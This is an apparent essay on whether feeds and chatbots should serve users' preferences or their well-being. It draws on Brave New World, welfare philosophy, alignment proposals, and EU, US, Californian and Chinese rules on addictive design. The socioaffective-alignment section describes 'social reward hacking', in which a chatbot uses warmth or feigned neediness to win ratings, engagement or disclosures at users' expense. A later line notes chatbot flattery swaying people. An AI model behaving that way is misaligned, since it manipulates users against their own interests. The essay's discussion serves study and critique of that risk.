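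Soma in Huxley's *Brave New World* is closer to the "experience pill" that Hindriks and Douven tested in 2018 than to Nozick's experience machine, because Huxley's citizens have real jobs and meet real people. The pill improves people's feelings without changing what they perceive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 53% of participants chose the pill, compared with 29% who chose the machine. So people may object less to engineered contentment when it leaves them in contact with the real world.

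Desire theorists have more difficulty than hedonists, because Mond has arranged for people to want what they get. Appealing to global desires doesn't help, because sleep-teaching in the nursery instilled those too. A desire theorist could use Parfit's comparison to argue that the citizens would have had stronger desires fulfilled in another life. This may be true of Helmholtz Watson, a writer of slogans who feels that he could write something important. But ordinary lives also contain more frustration, so Mond could reasonably claim that his citizens' desires are better satisfied on balance.

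Objective-list theorists can most easily explain why the citizens' lives are not good, because the citizens lack knowledge, deep friendship and control over their lives, and their rulers manipulate them from before birth. The objective list is less useful for deciding how to help the citizens now. Conditioning has made most of them dislike solitude and books, so on the hybrid view, giving them Shakespeare would do them little good, and they would have needed different childhoods to benefit from it.

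If Deci and Ryan are right that everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness, conditioning shouldn't be able to remove those needs. The citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* might well report that they feel free, capable and surrounded by friends, but their government gives them the drug soma every day, which suggests that something is still missing. Huxley invented this detail, though, and could have written about people who never needed the drug.

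The informed-preference theory has different implications for different castes. An informed Helmholtz would surely want to leave, and in the novel he chooses exile on a cold island where he thinks he will write better. The Epsilon lift operator is a harder case. He is briefly overjoyed by the sunlight whenever he reaches the roof, then goes back down when a voice tells him to. He would need a different brain to understand the other lives he might have had, and it isn't clear that the person with that brain could speak for him.

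## Other targets for optimisation and legal limits

Mustapha Mond could satisfy his citizens because he had already decided what they should want. A designer who stops optimising for clicks and ratings also risks deciding, in part, what users should want, because somebody has to choose what to optimise for instead. The main proposals differ mostly in who makes that choice.

### Norms that fit a system's role

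Zhi-Xuan and colleagues borrow the word "preferentism" from the philosophy of welfare for the approach they want to replace. They divide it into four theses:

1. People act roughly as if maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
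4. An AI system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

Against the first thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build preferences out of reasons and values, which don't always fit on one scale. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a cellist. If she considered the two careers exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for nursing would make her choose it, but it doesn't. So she considers neither career better, but she doesn't consider them equal either. A single utility score can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A reward model trained on her choices would still give each career a score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using ranges or several separate scores instead.

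They object to the second thesis partly because an agent can be rational without ranking every option against every other. Expected utility theory also doesn't distinguish good preferences from bad ones. For example, a man who always wants his chatbot to take his side has consistent preferences. The third thesis doesn't make clear what to do when a person's preferences change or conflict, and the fourth gives people a reason to exaggerate what they want so that it counts for more.

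Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate them. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general chatbot would follow the ideal of a good assistant. How much the user's preferences matter would depend on the role, from nearly everything when a system recommends a restaurant to a small part when it diagnoses a rash.

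Developers could then ask raters which answer a good adviser would give, instead of which answer they prefer. The man who quarrelled with his sister might prefer the reply that blames her and still admit that a good adviser would have asked for her side.

The case for role-based norms is philosophical, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The nearest evidence comes from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on these principles was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. So members of the public can write usable rules. But voting on rules still adds up preferences, and people who vote against the winning rules haven't agreed to them.

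Settling the norms is the main difficulty. A user's sister has a stake in what a chatbot tells him, but she isn't a customer and nobody would think to consult her. A general chatbot may edit a man's CV and console him ten minutes later, and those roles have different norms. Companion chatbots have no established role to copy, so a company can pick whichever comparison suits its product, such as an entertainer, who may charge by the month, rather than a friend, who shouldn't. Existing roles can also carry old prejudices, like those in 1950s manuals for secretaries. For now, companies mostly write the norms themselves, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec.

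### Feeds ranked by chosen values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* presents a system that lets each user choose which values to amplify or dampen in their feed. It uses the same 19 values as the audit of X's feed. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who drew up the list, arranged them in a circle so that compatible values sit near each other and conflicting ones, such as achievement and caring, sit apart. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each value, and the software combines these labels with the user's chosen weights to score the posts.

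Suppose the man gives caring a weight of 1 and novelty a weight of −0.5. A friend's post about looking after her mother, rated 5 for caring and 0 for novelty, scores 5. A guitar lesson, rated 1 for caring and 2 for novelty, scores 0. Strangers shouting in a car park, rated 0 for caring and 4 for novelty, score −2 and go to the bottom.

The researchers tested the method on people's own X feeds. In one experiment, with 141 people, they took the weights from a questionnaire about values. In the other, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Participants then saw the value-ranked feed and X's engagement ranking without labels. They could tell which was which, but their accuracy fell as they combined more values, eventually levelling off.

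The researchers compared the orderings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average across 188 feeds was 0.06, so the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two random orderings.

That is a large change, but shuffling the posts would also have given a τ near zero, so it isn't evidence of a better feed. The recognition test shows that the controls do what users ask, but not that users are better off or would keep the same settings for a month. A post can also express a value without serving it, as when somebody praises kindness to sell a course.

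The sliders record stated preferences, which have their usual weaknesses, but a general question about values may be easier to answer than one about an ideal feed, which some people needed a chatbot interview to describe. The researchers also warn that a platform or government could use the same method to set everyone's values centrally. Companies have some reason to resist giving users the controls, because engagement ranking keeps more users than a chronological feed does. They may lose less engagement than they fear, since earlier research cited in the paper found no measurable loss when posts with anti-democratic attitudes were ranked lower.

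### Training for later well-being

Denton and colleagues propose curing alignment myopia with long-horizon training, in which developers train chatbots on how people fare over months or years as well as on what they like now. They point out that recommender companies have already moved from counting clicks to estimating the similarly named "long-term value". Those companies mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back, which doesn't necessarily mean the feed did them any good.

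Social scientists measure longer-term effects with repeated diaries and panel studies, which question the same people at intervals. A developer could randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot, question them a year later, and train a model to predict their answers from early signs, such as whether they mention seeing friends. The developer could then use that model's predictions as a reward when training the chatbot. This would work only if the early signs captured most of the later effect, and the chatbot might learn to produce the signs without the benefit, for instance by getting people to talk about their friends.

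Small effects also require very large studies to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d² people in each group to reliably detect a difference of d standard deviations.

| Difference in well-being (SD) | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |

An effect as small as 0.02 could matter more than most things a health ministry does if it applies across hundreds of millions of users.

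The results would also arrive late. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, so a one-year follow-up would have left about three months to act on its findings. Denton and colleagues note that such evidence usually appears after developers have finished a model.

Learning from a year of someone's life also raises privacy concerns, because a company has to keep what she told a chatbot in January and link it to a record of how depressed she was in December. The most useful records would be about illness, marriage and money. Relying on volunteers would help, but people willing to share that much may not resemble other users.

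A quicker method is to simulate the outcome instead of waiting for it. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues had a chatbot advise on purchases and collected feedback after showing raters a simulation of what would follow, such as discovering that a product lacked a promised feature. Training on these delayed ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate ones. However, a missing feature is much easier to simulate than the slow decline of a friendship.

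Even with perfect data, someone has to choose how to measure well-being. Training on reported contentment would favour soma, the drug that keeps people content in *Brave New World*. Denton and colleagues accept that standards of well-being vary between people and cultures, and they ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. They also don't want one fixed idea of welfare to replace immediate preferences. Their approach is sensible, but it doesn't settle which measure to use.

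### Socioaffective alignment

In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues evaluate the relationship that develops between a user and a chatbot rather than single answers. They worry about "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues such as warmth or apparent neediness to get good ratings, longer conversations or personal disclosures at the expense of the user's well-being.

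The proposal is based on the three needs in self-determination theory. For competence, the question is whether a system should give people what they want now or help them become who they want to be. For autonomy, it is how a system can influence people without taking over their choices. For relatedness, it is how AI companionship can coexist with human relationships. Like constructive alignment, the proposal assumes that a chatbot will change its users and is concerned with whether the change is good.

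This research framework doesn't give developers a target to train on. The later British trial of warm and cold chatbots supports the central worry behind it, since warmth made conversations more engaging without improving mental health after a month. The three needs are no easier to measure here than elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues come closer to practical instructions. They want a chatbot to respond to "vulnerability situations", which combine the user's condition, the topic, the pattern of the relationship and product features such as permanent memory. Signs might include a user saying that nobody else understands her, or her distress when the service is down. The chatbot would adjust its replies without diagnosing her, and would drop its assessment when the situation changed. They also argue that removing warmth from every reply wouldn't make a chatbot safe, because coldness can hurt someone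 others have already disbelieved. Their approach still requires software to watch for distress, which many users would regard as diagnosis.

### Limits people set for themselves

Self-binding tools for screen time let people decide in a calm moment what they may do later, when they are more impulsive. Odysseus did the same when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

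The evidence for commitment devices is better than for the other proposals, but their effect depends on how hard they are to override. In a 2020 experiment on digital addiction, people who could set limits cut their use of the targeted apps by about a sixth. TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers, which they could dismiss by entering a passcode, reduced average use only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to company documents that NPR reported in 2024. In the Philippines, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered bank customers an account that locked their savings until a date or sum they had chosen. Only 28% accepted, but average savings among everyone offered the account rose by 81% in a year relative to a control group.

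When people bind themselves, an earlier decision overrides a later one, and the earlier decision isn't always right. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, might later have a good reason to order a pizza. A delay is a reasonable compromise. If cancelling a limit took 24 hours, most cravings would pass before the limit was lifted, but people who had really changed their minds could still remove it.

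The same idea could work for chatbots. The man could ask for a candid adviser and require a day's notice before it became less candid. But people who overestimate their self-control will set too few limits, and companies that earn money from attention have little reason to make those limits strong.

### The charge of paternalism

Every proposal that sets aside what people do and say faces an objection that goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), where he denied that a person's own good justifies forcing him to do anything. Applied to feeds and chatbots, it runs as follows:

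1. What people do and what they say are the only direct evidence of what they want.
2. A designer who sets both aside needs some other standard of what is good for them.
3. A company or a state will supply that standard. Neither knows a user's life as well as the user does, and both have interests of their own.
4. Adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly.
5. So replacing people's preferences with a judgement about their good wrongs them, and will often harm them too.

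The third step has a historical precedent. Within living memory, doctors and governments treated homosexuality as a disorder and claimed to be acting for the patient's benefit. A company that trained a chatbot to promote "flourishing" could likewise discourage an unusual religion, an open marriage or a life devoted to chess. Its users might never notice this influence, whereas they can see a law and campaign against it.

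Xu and colleagues add that protecting people by category makes this worse. Labelling someone vulnerable gives the system a reason to discount that person's own account of what they need. The list of vulnerable groups also never ends. They describe a 78-year-old who lives alone with heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which group's rules should apply. Under the strictest rules, the chatbot would be allowed to do less for him as his troubles increased.

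#### Overriding a preference and declining to exploit a weakness

The best reply is that a designer can decline to exploit a weakness without overriding a preference. A waiter who refuses to bring a man a second dessert overrides his preference. If the man has said he is on a diet, the waiter can instead stop parking the dessert trolley beside him. The man may eat less cake in both cases, but in the second he can have some whenever he asks.

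A rule could bar companies from using a person's viewing history to find the video most likely to keep them up past midnight. This would leave every video available, whereas deleting videos of people shouting would override the preferences of those who like them. People have a strong claim to choose for themselves, but companies have no comparable claim to exploit their weaknesses, so the rule would take little from anyone except the companies.

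A critic can object that calling something a weakness is already a judgement about what is good for people. That is true if the designer makes the judgement, but often the user makes it, by setting a limit, pressing "not interested" or saying the next day that he wishes he had gone to bed. If he has done none of these things, the designer has much less reason to step in. The distinction is also less clear when one feature serves some people and exploits others. Autoplay is convenient for somebody kneading dough, but it can keep a man on the sofa watching for longer than he wants. A switch lets both have what they want, though people can still disagree about which setting should be the default.

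The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that aren't really voluntary, such as those made under deception or compulsion, while hard paternalism protects them from choices they make freely and with full information. Mill himself allowed the soft kind, since he thought it right to stop a man from stepping onto a bridge he didn't know was unsafe. Soft paternalism would justify rules against false claims and hidden manipulation, but not stopping an adult who knows what an evening on the app will be like and wants it anyway.

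Some restrictions aren't paternalistic. The students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok want something that a shared rule could provide but none of them can get alone. That rule would also bind people who would rather keep the app, so it needs the ordinary justification for majority decisions. There is some sign of public demand for regulation. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 70% of respondents to a 2025 EU consultation wanted binding rules on addictive design. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may overstate support among Europeans generally.

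The objection applies most strongly to training for later well-being, where a company picks the measure and the user may never see it. It also applies to role-based norms when the company writes them alone. It applies only weakly to value-ranked feeds and hardly at all to limits that people choose.

### European rules on addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' well-being. In 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, has been applying it to their design.

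In February the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission held that rewarding users with new videos through infinite scroll could push them into "autopilot mode". This is close to the impulsive self in the two-selves model. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* (Fakti.bg) reports that the Commission named infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations.

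A third finding, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* of 6 November, went further by addressing the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender, in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image is shown more and more of them. Officials told journalists that they were addressing a business model. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports their claim that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking before.

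The suggested remedies matter most for the debate about preferences. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists relying more on users' explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* explains that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's wish to see less of something, so the "not interested" button may not be enough to change a feed. On this point the Commission wants TikTok to follow users' stated preferences when they conflict with viewing behaviour, rather than preferences chosen by the Commission.

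All three findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and a final decision could lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Nobody has yet measured how the changes would affect users.

#### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November the European Commission proposed a second set of rules, the Digital Fairness Act (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and cover nearly every business that sells to consumers, not only large platforms. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on it. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this bill and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's online safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

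Manipulation and addiction get separate articles. Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 17 would let adults switch off four kinds of feature, which Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists:

- automatic play, or content that runs on without regular stopping points
- notifications unconnected with the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often
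- features that simulate personal relationships

The last could apply to companion chatbots, and users could then turn off the chatbots' warmth. Minors wouldn't get these features at all, though businesses that the KIDS Act covers would be exempt.

Several clauses of the Digital Fairness Act deal with problems that researchers have met in studying preferences. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so consumer law would cover the choice to keep scrolling as well as the choice to buy. They also welcome the bill's recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, which is closer to Xu and colleagues' view than a list of vulnerable groups would be. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*,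 companies couldn't offer paid random rewards such as loot boxes to minors, and would have to disclose the odds and let adults switch these rewards off. Such rewards are the nearest thing in an app to a variable-ratio schedule. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that a breach had distorted anyone's decision, so it wouldn't need to show what users would otherwise have wanted.

The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a ban on any personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the article on advertising covers only minors and sensitive personal data.

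The off switch is the most disputed part of the bill. It leaves the choice to adults, so anyone who likes autoplay can keep it, but people whose self-control the product has worn down have to find a setting and use it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the bill leaves too much of the work to users. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that Social Democrats in the European Parliament want addictive features off until a user turns them on, and that the Green negotiator called the opt-out a "historic mistake".

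Turning the features off by default seems the better rule. Adults keep the same options, and the small effort of changing a setting falls on those who want the features rather than those who struggle with them. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, but the figure depends on how many people use the switches.

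### American court cases and California's chatbot law

In the United States, much of the law on addictive design is developing through lawsuits. A federal statute, Section 230, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs challenge the product's design instead. In November 2023, the judge overseeing the main group of federal cases let some of these claims proceed, including claims that platforms gave users no way to restrict their own time and made accounts hard to delete. But she held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms.

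In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. In September TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing to pay the state at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, as Khaleej Times reports. Both cases rely on claims that the apps addicted young users. They are weak evidence about users in general, because the verdict concerned one person and the settlement did not establish whether TikTok had caused harm.

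A lawsuit against Character.AI has raised the question of whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has ruled on the question.

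California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect the same month. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it mainly addresses deception and the protection of minors. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users it knows to be minors, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue. Legislators removed a clause from an earlier version that would have required operators to take steps against giving rewards at unpredictable intervals.

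The disclosure rule addresses a real deception, but it probably won't do much to protect people from flattery, which swayed participants in the experiments on conflicts even when they believed it came from AI.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law in regulating a product's purpose. It barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before minors could use a service for emotional companionship.

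This approach bases its limits on dependence and manipulation as well as age, and it comes close to what Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues ask for. It also illustrates the third step of the paternalism objection. A state that can forbid companies to manipulate people's emotions can also decide which emotional influences count as healthy, and the Chinese government already controls much of what its citizens may read.

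| Measure | Concepts it relies on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act findings on TikTok and Meta | Addiction, risk to well-being | Preliminary |
| Digital Fairness Act | Manipulation, addiction, age | Proposed |
| US design lawsuits | Addiction, negligence, age | Verdicts and settlements in individual cases |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Deception, age, risk of suicide | In force since January 2026 |
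| China's rules on human-like AI | Dependence, manipulation, age | In force since July 2026 |

There is little evidence so far on how any of these measures affects users, and an older Chinese rule gives some reason for caution. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data covered players of all ages without identifying minors, so they might have missed a fall among children. Still, a rule based on age works only if a company knows its users' ages, and teenagers can borrow a parent's account.
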